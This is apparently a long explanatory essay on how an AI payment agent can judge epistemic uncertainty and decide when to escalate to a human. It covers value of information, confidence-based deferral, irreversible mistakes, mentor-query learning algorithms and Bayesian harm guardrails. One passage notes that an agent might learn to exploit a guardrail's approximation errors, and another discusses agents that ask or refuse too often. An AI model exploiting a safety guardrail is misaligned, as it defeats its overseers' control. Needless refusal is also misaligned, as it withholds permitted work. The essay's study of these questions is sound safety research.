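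Bickford Smith and colleagues start instead from the decision, and define a system's uncertainty as the lowest expected loss it can achieve with its present beliefs. With squared error this equals the variance, and with the logarithmic loss common in machine learning it equals the entropy. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) already gave measures of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty based on a broad family of losses. Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and drop the claim that a model contains a fixed amount of each. They ask how much new data from a stated source would reduce the expected loss, which depends on the loss used, the learning method and how the data are collected. If the system updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference, this reduction is the value of information.

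On this view, the uncertainty about the next payment is $100 for both escrow deposits and regular invoices. For escrow deposits, a specialist who knows the error rate would reduce it by $67, and a report on one past deposit would reduce it by $8.50. Neither reduction is the only correct measure of epistemic uncertainty. This seems right for an escalation gate, because each escalation puts a particular question to a particular reviewer. Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn that a system with little data can estimate these reductions very badly.

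*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple case in which the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the reducible kind, fails. A single hidden coin toss determines every outcome in region 1. All the training data come from region 0, where outcomes are unrelated coin tosses. By the usual mathematical measure, the uncertainty about region 1 is entirely epistemic, yet no amount of data from region 0 reduces it. One observation from region 1 removes it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only a different source can. If escrow deposits go wrong for reasons unconnected with ordinary invoices, more invoices won't help the payment agent, but asking someone who knows escrow might.

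Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply to Bickford Smith and colleagues from much the same starting point. The usual way to score a model is to draw outcomes from reality and see how well the model predicted them. They reverse this: they draw outcomes from the model's beliefs and score how plausible those outcomes are in reality. The average score over possible trained models, which they call the expected subjective risk, splits into three parts:

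- grounding, the distance between the models' average prediction and the truth
- disagreement, how much the models' predictions differ from that average
- entropy, the average uncertainty within each model's prediction

With logarithmic loss, disagreement and entropy are exactly the standard measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, respectively. Those measures leave out grounding, which a system can't compute without knowing the truth. If the optimistic prior for escrow deposits is wrong, the error is in the grounding term, and neither the mean nor the spread of Beta(0.1, 9.9) will reveal it. Every dollar figure for the value of information has the same weakness.

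Alamri and colleagues also argue that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, which may be data, computing power or a more flexible model. In one of their experiments, a model that could draw only straight lines had to separate two classes whose true boundary was curved. It was more uncertain than it should have been, and more data didn't help, so the usual test would have classed the excess as aleatoric. Larger neural networks removed it. In the same experiments, a flexible model trained on few examples was overconfident at first. More data made it more uncertain but brought it closer to the truth, so a fall in uncertainty doesn't prove that a model has improved.

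According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the old terms, arguing that the split is meaningful once one states the modelling setup and that the critics have found faults in particular formulas. The practical difference is small, because all sides now agree that anyone who calls an uncertainty reducible has to say how it can be reduced.

### A Bayesian gate with two quantities

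Within Bayesian theory, then, the two questions do remain separate, but they lead to different actions. Expected loss decides between executing and handing over. The value of information decides whether to consult someone first. Both are in dollars, and the threshold for the second is the price of asking. For the four types of payment, with a $20 consultation that reveals the true error rate and no later payments to consider, the results are:

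| Payment | Better option without asking | Value of learning the error rate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular supplier's invoice | Execute ($100) | $1.33 | Execute |
| Handwritten invoice | Hand over ($150) | Less than 1 cent | Hand over |
| Foreign escrow deposit | Execute ($100) | $67 | Consult |
| Account changed by email | Hand over ($150) | $41 | Consult |

The original two-trigger gate stopped the same three payments, so τ was a reasonable stand-in here. But the gate doesn't specify what the agent should do with them, and spread ranks them in the wrong order for how useful a question would be. The account changed by email has more than twice the spread of the escrow deposit (6.6 percentage points against 3), yet an answer about it is worth less. The agent would already hand that payment over, so asking can't prevent a costly mistake. It can only save the $150 handover in the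 40% of cases where the true error rate is low enough to pay.

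## Can thin evidence be a reason to defer in itself?

The Bayesian reason to consult someone about the escrow deposit was that the answer might change the decision. Another tradition in decision theory holds that the amount of evidence behind a probability matters in itself. On that view, an agent could reasonably act on a well-supported probability of 1% and decline to act when the same figure rests on little evidence.

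### The weight of evidence

In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the total amount of evidence relevant to a conclusion its "weight". He distinguished this from the conclusion's probability, which depends on the balance between the evidence for and against it. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with an urn whose proportions are unknown. The probability of drawing white is 50% for both, but the first 50% has more weight. The payment agent's two 1% error rates differ in the same way.

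High weight doesn't always mean a narrow distribution. Keynes gave a numerical example in which new evidence rules out the middle of a range and leaves the remaining values more spread out. Something similar would happen to the payment agent if its first escrow deposit went wrong. There would be more evidence about its error rate, but the standard deviation of that rate would rise from 3 to 8.7 percentage points. A gate that measures epistemic uncertainty by spread would treat the new evidence as a loss of knowledge.

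Keynes wasn't sure that weight had much practical importance. He found it hard to think of a clear case where it should change a decision. He also saw no principle for how much evidence to collect before acting, a question that value-of-information calculations now address. But *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points to a footnote in his later *General Theory* where he distinguishes "very uncertain" from "very improbable" and refers back to weight.

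### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg described a clear case in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). There are two urns of 100 balls. Urn I holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. A person bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and wins $100 if they are right. Most people don't care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for both colours they would rather bet on Urn II than on Urn I.

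No probabilities fit these choices. The first preference implies that red is more likely in Urn II than in Urn I, and the second implies the same for black. The two probabilities have to add up to one in each urn, so they can't both be true.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
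| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. The first choice requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which means P(black) > P(red). The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so yellow shouldn't affect the choice between them. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation for Bayesian decision theory, called this the sure-thing principle.

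Ellsberg collected the answers informally, so they don't measure how common the pattern is, although Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call it ubiquitous. He was more interested in what people did once they saw that their choices conflicted with the axioms. Some, such as Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Many others thought it over and stood by their choices, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him. Careful people can persist in a mistake, but their persistence makes it harder to defend the claim that the axioms are obviously what a rational person would want to follow.

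Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond to the "ambiguity" of their information, which depends on its amount, type, reliability and agreement. Adjusting the probability can't account for ambiguity, because the probability already reflects all the evidence about which event is more likely. Ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of evidence, if that evidence conflicts.

### Belief as a set of distributions

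A set of probability distributions can represent the difference between the two urns, which a single distribution can't. The set for Urn II contains only a 50% chance of red, while the set for Urn I might contain every chance from 25% to 75%. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends using this kind of imprecision to measure weight.

Someone who holds a set of distributions needs a new rule for choosing. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for choosing the act whose lowest expected payoff across the set is highest. The lowest expected payoff is $25 for either bet on Urn I and $50 for a bet on Urn II. In the three-colour urn, the chance of black can be anything from zero to two-thirds, so the lowest expected payoffs for bets I to IV are $33, $0, $33 and $67. The rule therefore gives both of the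 common choices.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a unanimity rule instead. A decision-maker prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. If the ranking depends on the distribution, the decision-maker has no preference and stays with the status quo. The rule does not rank either pair of bets in the three-colour urn.

Neither rule depends on how much is at stake. If the set of probabilities for Urn I runs from 0 to 100%, the worst-case rule applies the same worst-case probability to a $1 bet as to a $1 billion bet. The unanimity rule also gives no value for deferring, since it identifies when a preference is missing but not how much avoiding the choice would be worth.

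In 1982, the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin took a more graded approach, ranking probability distributions by "epistemic reliability" and discussing a worst-case procedure that uses only those that are reliable enough. Hill (2018) notes in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* that they had no formal account of how reliable a distribution must be for a given decision.

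### Hill's rule for deferring

Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, uses the stakes of a decision to set how much confidence it requires. He represents belief as nested sets of probability distributions. The smallest set holds a single distribution, the person's best guess. Larger sets represent higher levels of confidence, because the person firmly holds any statement that is true of every distribution in a large set. The higher the stakes, the larger the set the person has to use.

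The full rule is in Hill (2015), *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*. Let x be the price of deferring and k the cost of deciding without the required confidence, which rises with the level required. Then:

1. If one option is best under every distribution in the required set, choose it.
2. If no option is, and k is no greater than x, choose the option that is best on the best guess alone.
3. Otherwise, defer.

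An earlier version of the model, in *Deferral, incomplete preferences and confidence*, puts no price on deferring, so the person defers whenever their confidence falls short of what the stakes require.

Suppose the payment agent can also refuse a payment, at a flat cost of $200 in delays and complaints. For a $10,000 payment, paying is then better than refusing if the error rate is below 2%. Handing the payment over still costs $150. Let the required set run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the agent's posterior for the error rate on payments of this size, and let the best guess be the posterior mean.

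| Payment | Error rates in the set | Expected loss if paid | Best option throughout the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular supplier's invoice | 0.6% to 1.4% | $60 to $140 | Pay |
| Handwritten invoice | 2.3% to 3.7% | $230 to $370 | Refuse |
| Foreign escrow deposit | 0% to 2.8% | $0 to $280 | None |
| Account changed by email | 0.1% to 13.6% | $9 to $1,360 | None |

The agent pays the regular invoice at step 1. It takes the escrow deposit to step 2, because paying is better at some error rates in the set and refusing is better at others. If k is $80, less than the $150 cost of handing the decision to a human, the agent uses its best guess of 1% and pays. If k is $200, it hands the decision to a human. The agent pays a $20 escrow deposit at step 1, even though the threshold τ would stop the payment, because paying is better at every error rate in the set.

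Taking the sets from a posterior is convenient here, but an agent that can assign a probability to each error rate can also average over them, which leads back to the Bayesian's $100. Hill therefore treats confidence as a separate judgement without numbers. A person only has to be able to say that they are more confident in one statement than in another.

### Why this isn't the value of information

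Hill separates the two ideas with two bets on the same event, one with $1 million to win or lose and one with $10. Someone might pay to delegate the large bet because another person knows more about the event. That person knows just as much when the bet is small, so if their knowledge is worth $50,000 on the large bet, it should be worth 50 cents on the small one, assuming that the value of money is proportional to its amount. Someone who defers only for information and would pay to delegate the large bet must therefore also be willing to pay something to delegate the small one.

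Under Hill's rule, the same person may pay to delegate the $1 million bet but refuse to delegate the $10 bet even for free. The $10 bet may require so little confidence that the person's beliefs are firm enough to decide it at step 1. The reason for deferring lies in the person's own beliefs and the size of the bet, regardless of who they would defer to.

Hill then combines the two reasons. When no option is best throughout the required set, the value of deferring is

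V = I + k,

where I is the ordinary value of the other person's information, after subtracting the price of deferring. The agent defers if V is positive.

For the escrow deposit, a handover costs $150 and deciding alone has an expected loss of $100, so I is −$50. The agent should hand the payment over if k is more than $50, meaning the organisation would pay more than $50 to avoid having the decision made on thin evidence. Thin evidence is then enough reason to escalate, which answers the Bayesian objection to a second trigger. For the account changed by email, the agent's best option on its own is to refuse, with an expected loss of $200. I is then +$50, so a handover is worthwhile even if k is zero.

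Hill describes k as a psychological cost and supports this with evidence about people. Investors keep paying fund managers whose results don't seem to justify their fees, and some people consult horoscopes before important decisions. He thinks they may be seeking relief from a difficult choice as well as information. That might explain the behaviour without justifying it. A payment agent has no discomfort to relieve, so the organisation has to set k as a matter of policy, and the theory's only guidance is that k should rise with the confidence required.

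A second problem arises with handwritten invoices. The agent is confident that refusing is better than paying, so it refuses at step 1, which costs $200, when a handover would have cost $150. The combined model also starts with step 1, which doesn't check whether a reviewer could do better than the agent's best option. A confidence rule can therefore add to an expected-loss trigger in an escalation gate, but it can't replace one.

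The dependence on stakes also creates a loophole. Hill gives the example of a person who is confident enough to borrow $500 for an investment, and then another $500, but who would defer if asked to choose between borrowing nothing, $500 and $1,000. Hill thinks this is reasonable because more is at stake in the three-way choice. With a gate, however, someone could split a large payment into small ones, each of which needs less confidence than the total would. To prevent this, the gate would have to add up linked payments before choosing the required set.

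### Sure losses and unwanted information

Bayesians have long argued that anyone whose betting odds break the laws of probability can be sold a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Hill replies that this argument assumes a single price at which a person would either buy or sell each bet. If an urn of 100 balls has at least 10 black and at least 20 white, a cautious person might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that returns $1 million if a ball drawn from it is black, and sell the same bet for no less than $800,000. That person would not trade at any price in between, and is not exposed to a sure loss. Hill shows that this is also true when the prices depend on the stakes.

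Avoiding ambiguity is harder to defend when choices are made over time. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that people who avoid ambiguity will make plans they later abandon and turn down free information. The three-colour urn can illustrate both criticisms. A person who uses the worst-case rule prefers bet IV (black or yellow), whose lowest expected payoff is $67, to bet III (red or yellow), whose lowest is $33. Now suppose someone will reveal whether the ball is yellow before the person has to commit to a bet.

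If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, only red and black remain, and the person updates every distribution in the set. The chance of red is now between one-third and one, and the chance of black is between zero and two-thirds. The worst-case rule now favours red, so the person switches from bet IV to bet III. Judged from the start, being told about yellow turns a bet worth $67 into one worth $33. The person would therefore pay up to about $33 not to be told, whereas for a Bayesian free information can't have a negative value.

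Someone who plans ahead can foresee the switch, but to avoid it they have to refuse the information.

In a short reply, Hill acknowledges that the dispute is long-standing but argues that Bayesianism's trouble with severe uncertainty outweighs any advantage it has in choices over time. He cites Marciano Siniscalchi's 2009 response in support. The argument is fair for a single decision for which nobody has good probabilities, but it is less reassuring for a system that makes thousands of payments and is often offered easy checks, because turning those down would be a serious fault.

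However, the example depends on the worst-case rule. Hill's deferral rule uses unanimity, which doesn't rank bets III and IV beforehand or red and black afterwards. If the stakes are high enough to require the whole set and deferring has little downside, the person defers both times and never makes a plan that they later abandon. This doesn't settle the dispute, because critics have other arguments about choices over time against missing preferences. But it is a reason to prefer unanimity to the worst-case rule when escalation is available.

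### Two scales in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, already reports probability and confidence separately. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, reproduces the IPCC's guidance to its authors. Likelihood terms stand for probability ranges: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the evidence and how consistent it is. Under the guidance, confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", and authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. That would rule out using the phrase for the untossed bent coin.

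Many findings carry both a likelihood label and a confidence label. For example, the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, is 3°C. It considers a value between 2.5°C and 4°C likely, with high confidence, and a value below 5°C very likely, with only medium confidence.

Hill reads these labels as nested sets. A policymaker first decides how much confidence the decision calls for, then uses every finding that has at least that much. The policymaker therefore chooses how cautious to be and leaves judging the evidence to the scientists. For example, a sea wall planner who accepts medium confidence can put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 5°C at no more than 10%. If the wall protects enough people to require high confidence, the planner can't use that finding. The planner can still use the 2.5°C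 to 4°C range, but it leaves up to about a one-in-three chance of a value outside it, and all of that chance could lie above 5°C.

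## What changes when a mistake cannot be undone?

A wrong payment has so far cost $10,000, which the company can absorb. The agent can therefore learn by trial and error, for instance by executing the first escrow deposit to see what happens. If one wrong deposit would bankrupt the company, the agent could still learn from it that escrow deposits are dangerous, but there would be no later deposits where it could apply the lesson.

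Nearly all learning algorithms with proven guarantees assume that mistakes are recoverable, for example because the loss from any one action is capped or because the agent returns to its starting point after each attempt. These algorithms try every kind of action, see what works, and make up for early losses later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent can find out only by taking one of the actions.

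### The value of waiting

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers development that permanently destroys a natural area. Preserving the area keeps both options open, so there is an extra reason to wait if better information will arrive with time. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

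Suppose a report due next week will reveal the true error rate for escrow deposits. If the agent can't recall a payment, waiting for the report is worth $67, the same as the specialist's answer earlier, minus the cost of the delay. But if the agent could still cancel the payment for free next week, waiting would be worth nothing, because the agent could pay now and cancel if the report showed that the error rate was too high.

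Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's original setting, the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. An agent that can learn about an action only by taking it gains nothing from waiting, so it needs another source of information, such as a person who already knows what to do.

### A model with a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a person it can ask for help, called the mentor. At each step the agent receives an input, such as a payment request, and either chooses an action itself or queries the mentor. A query hands the decision to the mentor. The agent takes the action the mentor chooses and can learn from the answer by remembering it.

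The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. "Catastrophe" here means any irreparable mistake. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs:

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

In this model, regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want an algorithm whose regret and query rate both approach zero as T grows.

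Because the payoffs multiply, small risks compound quickly. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, and about a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. When mistakes cannot be undone, the total risk has to shrink, but standard learning theory requires only that the average regret per step shrink to zero, which an agent can achieve while its total risk keeps growing.

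The agent never observes the payoffs. In real life, people can see whether a catastrophe has happened, but not how likely it was.

The mentor's answers are useful only if they carry over to similar cases. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. If the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor would do for another input x′, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's own action for x by at most

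L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know.

### Why rare queries can fail

Even with local generalisation, any algorithm whose rate of querying the mentor falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Its regret approaches 1, the largest possible value, as the time horizon T grows, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

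To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and a query in one section gives no information about the others. The number of sections grows faster than the number of queries, so the agent has to guess in most sections. The number of sections also grows more slowly than the number of steps, which keeps each wrong guess risky enough for the total risk to matter.

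For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query. Each wrong action has at most a 1-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent guesses wrong in about half of those sections, or on roughly 450,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe on all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

### When asking for help works

A mentor in that example follows 10,000 unrelated rules. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. They prove it under either of two conditions:

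- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. Rules of the form "pay anything below a certain amount" have a VC dimension of 1. The inputs must also be "smooth", meaning that they don't concentrate too heavily on a small part of the range.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity. An adversary may then choose every input.

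The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a list of candidate policies, all with equal weight.
2. At randomly chosen steps, query the mentor and lower the weight of the policies that would have acted differently.
3. At other steps, draw a policy from the list, favouring those with more weight, and treat its action as a proposal.
4. Search a memory of past cases for the most similar one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If the distance to it exceeds a threshold, query the mentor and add the answer to the memory. Otherwise, execute the proposal.

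The distance test in step 4 applies an uncertainty threshold τ but no loss threshold λ. The algorithm never estimates loss, so its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation.

If the agent proposes paying a regular supplier's invoice, it will probably find a very similar invoice that the mentor paid. It will find nothing similar to the first escrow deposit, so it will query the mentor. The test also depends on the action, so the agent will query the mentor before paying a kind of invoice that the mentor has seen many times and always refused.

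The weights limit how many of the agent's actions differ from the mentor's, and the distance test limits the extra risk from each to L times the threshold. When a single number describes each input, the agent can take roughly 100 such actions in a million steps, each adding at most 1 in 10,000 of risk, for a total of at most about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A longer planned run needs a smaller threshold because it has more opportunities for catastrophe.

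The guarantee depends on local generalisation. Without it, a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm with rare queries can avoid every such departure, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension. Even with local generalisation, the agent is guaranteed only to be almost as safe as the mentor. They suggest that it may be better not to build an application for which no reliably safe mentor exists.

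### When actions change later situations

The 2024 model compares the mentor and the agent on the same inputs. This leaves out one way a mistake can be irreversible, which is by changing every later decision, as when an agent empties the company's account.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues covers agents whose actions affect the situations they meet later, with no resets and infinitely many possible situations. The mentor and the agent start from the same place and follow their own paths, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent incurs regret at every later step. Some earlier definitions compare the two only from wherever the agent has ended up. Under those definitions, the agent in Hell would count as a success because it does as well there as anyone could.

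Plaut and colleagues prove that regret in this setting is at most T + 1 times the regret in a version of the catastrophe problem that adds payoffs instead of multiplying them. Since the catastrophe problem's regret approaches zero, the average regret per step in this setting does too. The agent can therefore earn nearly as much as the mentor on average, while querying at a rate that also approaches zero. They also show that the distance test can be added to a wide range of learning algorithms designed for recoverable mistakes, so the gate can be separate from the system that proposes the actions.

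### When there is no mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing, which always has a payoff of zero. Acting can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut assume that the agent has a policy that works in familiar cases, and that the policy's payoff changes gradually as cases become less familiar.

The algorithm never acts on inputs more than a fixed distance from familiar ones. Within that distance, it learns by trial and error, because mistakes there are bad but not catastrophic. It divides the area into small blocks and keeps acting in each one until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful.

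An agent needs some rule for holding back on unfamiliar inputs. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, there are environments in which any algorithm that always acts on the first step has infinite expected regret. But if every input is far from familiar, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee a low average regret, because doing nothing never shows what would have happened if the agent had acted.

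### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) approaches irreparable mistakes through the agent's beliefs about the world. It describes a committee whose members hold different theories, all of which fit the evidence equally well and one of which is true. The average of the members' estimates of the probability of harm may be too low, because the member with the true theory may be in a minority. The highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

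Real theories aren't equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues first discard the least plausible ones. They rank the theories by posterior probability, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let P* be the prior probability of the true theory. Then:

If α < δ × P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest harm probability among the theories kept.

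This holds at every step and for every action the agent considers. A guardrail based on it refuses any action whose highest harm probability exceeds a limit C.

The proof relies on the true theory's posterior rarely falling far below its prior. The chance that the posterior ever drops below δ × P* is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, the true theory remains in the set, so the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one.

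Suppose the payment agent has three theories about the firm behind the escrow deposit, and that "harm" means a loss that would bankrupt the company:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm is sound | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| The firm is badly run | 8% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| The firm is a front for fraud | 2% | 30% | 0.60% |

The average probability of harm is 0.73%, so a guardrail that uses the average and a limit of 1% allows the payment. With α = 1%, the fraud theory stays in the set because its posterior of 2% is more than 1% of the total. The bound is then 30%, and a guardrail that uses the bound blocks the payment. With α = 5%, the fraud theory drops out, the bound falls to 0.5%, and the payment goes through.

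If the three theories have equal priors, the bound holds with a probability of almost 97% for α = 1% and almost 85% for α = 5%. Lowering α makes the bound more likely to hold, but it also means considering less plausible theories.

The Bayesian objection to a second trigger applies here too, because the average of 0.73% already includes the fraud theory at its proper weight. The bound makes sense for an organisation that wants a guarantee about the true probability of harm and will give up some good actions to get it. This is a worst-case rule over a set of probabilities determined by the posterior. It needs only one threshold on harm, because thin evidence leaves more probabilities in the set and so tends to raise the bound.

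### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game. At each of up to 25 steps, an agent chooses one of ten options. Each option has ten visible yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of those features that also appear on a hidden list. The agent initially treats all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learns about the hidden list from noisy rewards. If a reward exceeds a set level, the game "explodes" and ends, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to end it.

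The experiment compared several guardrails over 10,000 games for each setting. One guardrail used the average probability of harm, and another used the true probability, which would be unknown in practice.

- The cheating guardrail almost eliminated explosions when the limit C was strict. At C = 10%, the agent often died even with this guardrail. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of 25-step games would end in one.
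- The guardrail based on the average also prevented explosions at strict limits. At looser limits, the agent died often and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.
- The guardrail based on the bound depended heavily on α. With α near zero, it refused almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it refused very little and the agent often died. In between, it performed about as well as the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

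This is weak support for using the bound in place of the average. The guarantee requires a very small α in this game. The true list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so α has to be below about 0.00005 for the bound to hold with 95% probability. At any α above 1/1,024, the proposition guarantees nothing. In a separate test without a guardrail, when α was large, the bound usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

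### Similarity or a prior

The distance test and the harm bound rest on different assumptions. Plaut and colleagues do not need a prior over possible worlds, and they avoid one because posteriors are hard to compute in complex environments. They assume instead that similar cases call for similar actions. In their 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a distance measure based on size alone would break the assumption, and the two spots would have to count as dissimilar. Similarly, a payment to a fraudster may differ from a genuine one by only a few digits of the account number.

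Bengio and colleagues' method requires neither a measure of similarity nor a mentor. The theories it uses can make predictions about cases unlike any the agent has seen. But its guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability. If an employee at a sound escrow firm is diverting deposits, none of the three theories in the example is true, so the guarantee does not cover the payment.

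Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already combined a prior of this kind with a mentor. Their agent collects the most probable world models until they cover a fraction β of the posterior, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models. To decide whether to query the mentor, it samples a world model and a mentor model from its posterior and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would get. It hands over the decision if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

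Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of a query approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody specifies the event in advance. For any event in a broad class, the agent's models include one that matches the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. While the agent still considers that model, causing the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent will choose another action or query the mentor. This also applies to harmless or beneficial events, which is a serious restriction for an agent meant to do new things.

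### The cost of so much caution

All these methods may ask or refuse too often. In the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the bound on queries grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is how many numbers describe each situation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for a million steps this comes to about 32,000 queries when n = 1, 534,000 when n = 10 and 934,000 when n = 100. The query rate still approaches zero eventually, but an agent with a detailed description of each payment could spend its whole working life asking about most of them. These are worst-case figures, and real payments may cluster in ways that need far fewer queries.

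Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting it with existing data, since it currently learns only from queries. That could remove many queries about regular invoices, but not those about escrow deposits, because the payment agent has no past cases of them.

The harm bound could be overcautious because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it. The guardrail also has to estimate the posterior and find the most pessimistic plausible theory while the agent is running. They propose training neural networks to approximate these calculations, but the agent might learn to exploit the approximation errors.

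Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for complex environments either. In a post about the work, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and questions how useful a very pessimistic agent would be.

An organisation can reduce unnecessary questions by using these tests only for actions that it can't undo. It is worth risking an unnecessary question about a deposit that could bankrupt the company, but asking about every monthly invoice would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Even then, the distance test has to flag the dangerous deposit as unfamiliar. If the measured distance is too small, the agent makes the deposit without asking anyone. The proofs by Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent measures distances perfectly, which they compare to having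 a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built such a detector.

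## How is epistemic uncertainty measured for a proposed action?

Two numbers, a and b, described the payment agent's beliefs about each type of payment, so the spread of those beliefs was easy to calculate. Given an invoice, a neural network outputs a single probability of error with no measure of spread. That probability can be 1% whether the network was trained on a thousand similar invoices or none. Hofman and colleagues point out that a system that commits to a single model has no epistemic uncertainty in the formal sense, because it treats that model's probabilities as the true probabilities. Measuring epistemic uncertainty therefore takes more than one ordinary prediction.

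### Where the spread comes from

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. For neural networks, it is usually built by training one design several times from different random starting points. Disagreement among the members serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty, because they should agree where the data determine the answer and disagree where the data leave it open. This assumes that random starts give a fair sample of the models that fit the data. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that training takes so much computation that most ensembles have only five to ten members, which can leave many plausible predictions unrepresented. If all ten members have learned from ordinary invoices that payments rarely go wrong, they may all give the escrow deposit a 1% chance of going wrong.

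A Bayesian would instead average over every possible setting of the network's parameters, weighted by the posterior. Researchers can't compute this average exactly for a large network, so they sample parameters from an approximate posterior. The Laplace approximation trains one network, fits a bell curve around its parameters and draws new parameters from the curve. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during prediction as well as training. Each run then uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the predictions measures the uncertainty. Both methods need only one trained network, but they sample only networks similar to it and can miss very different explanations of the same data. With dropout, the spread also depends on how many units the designer chooses to switch off.

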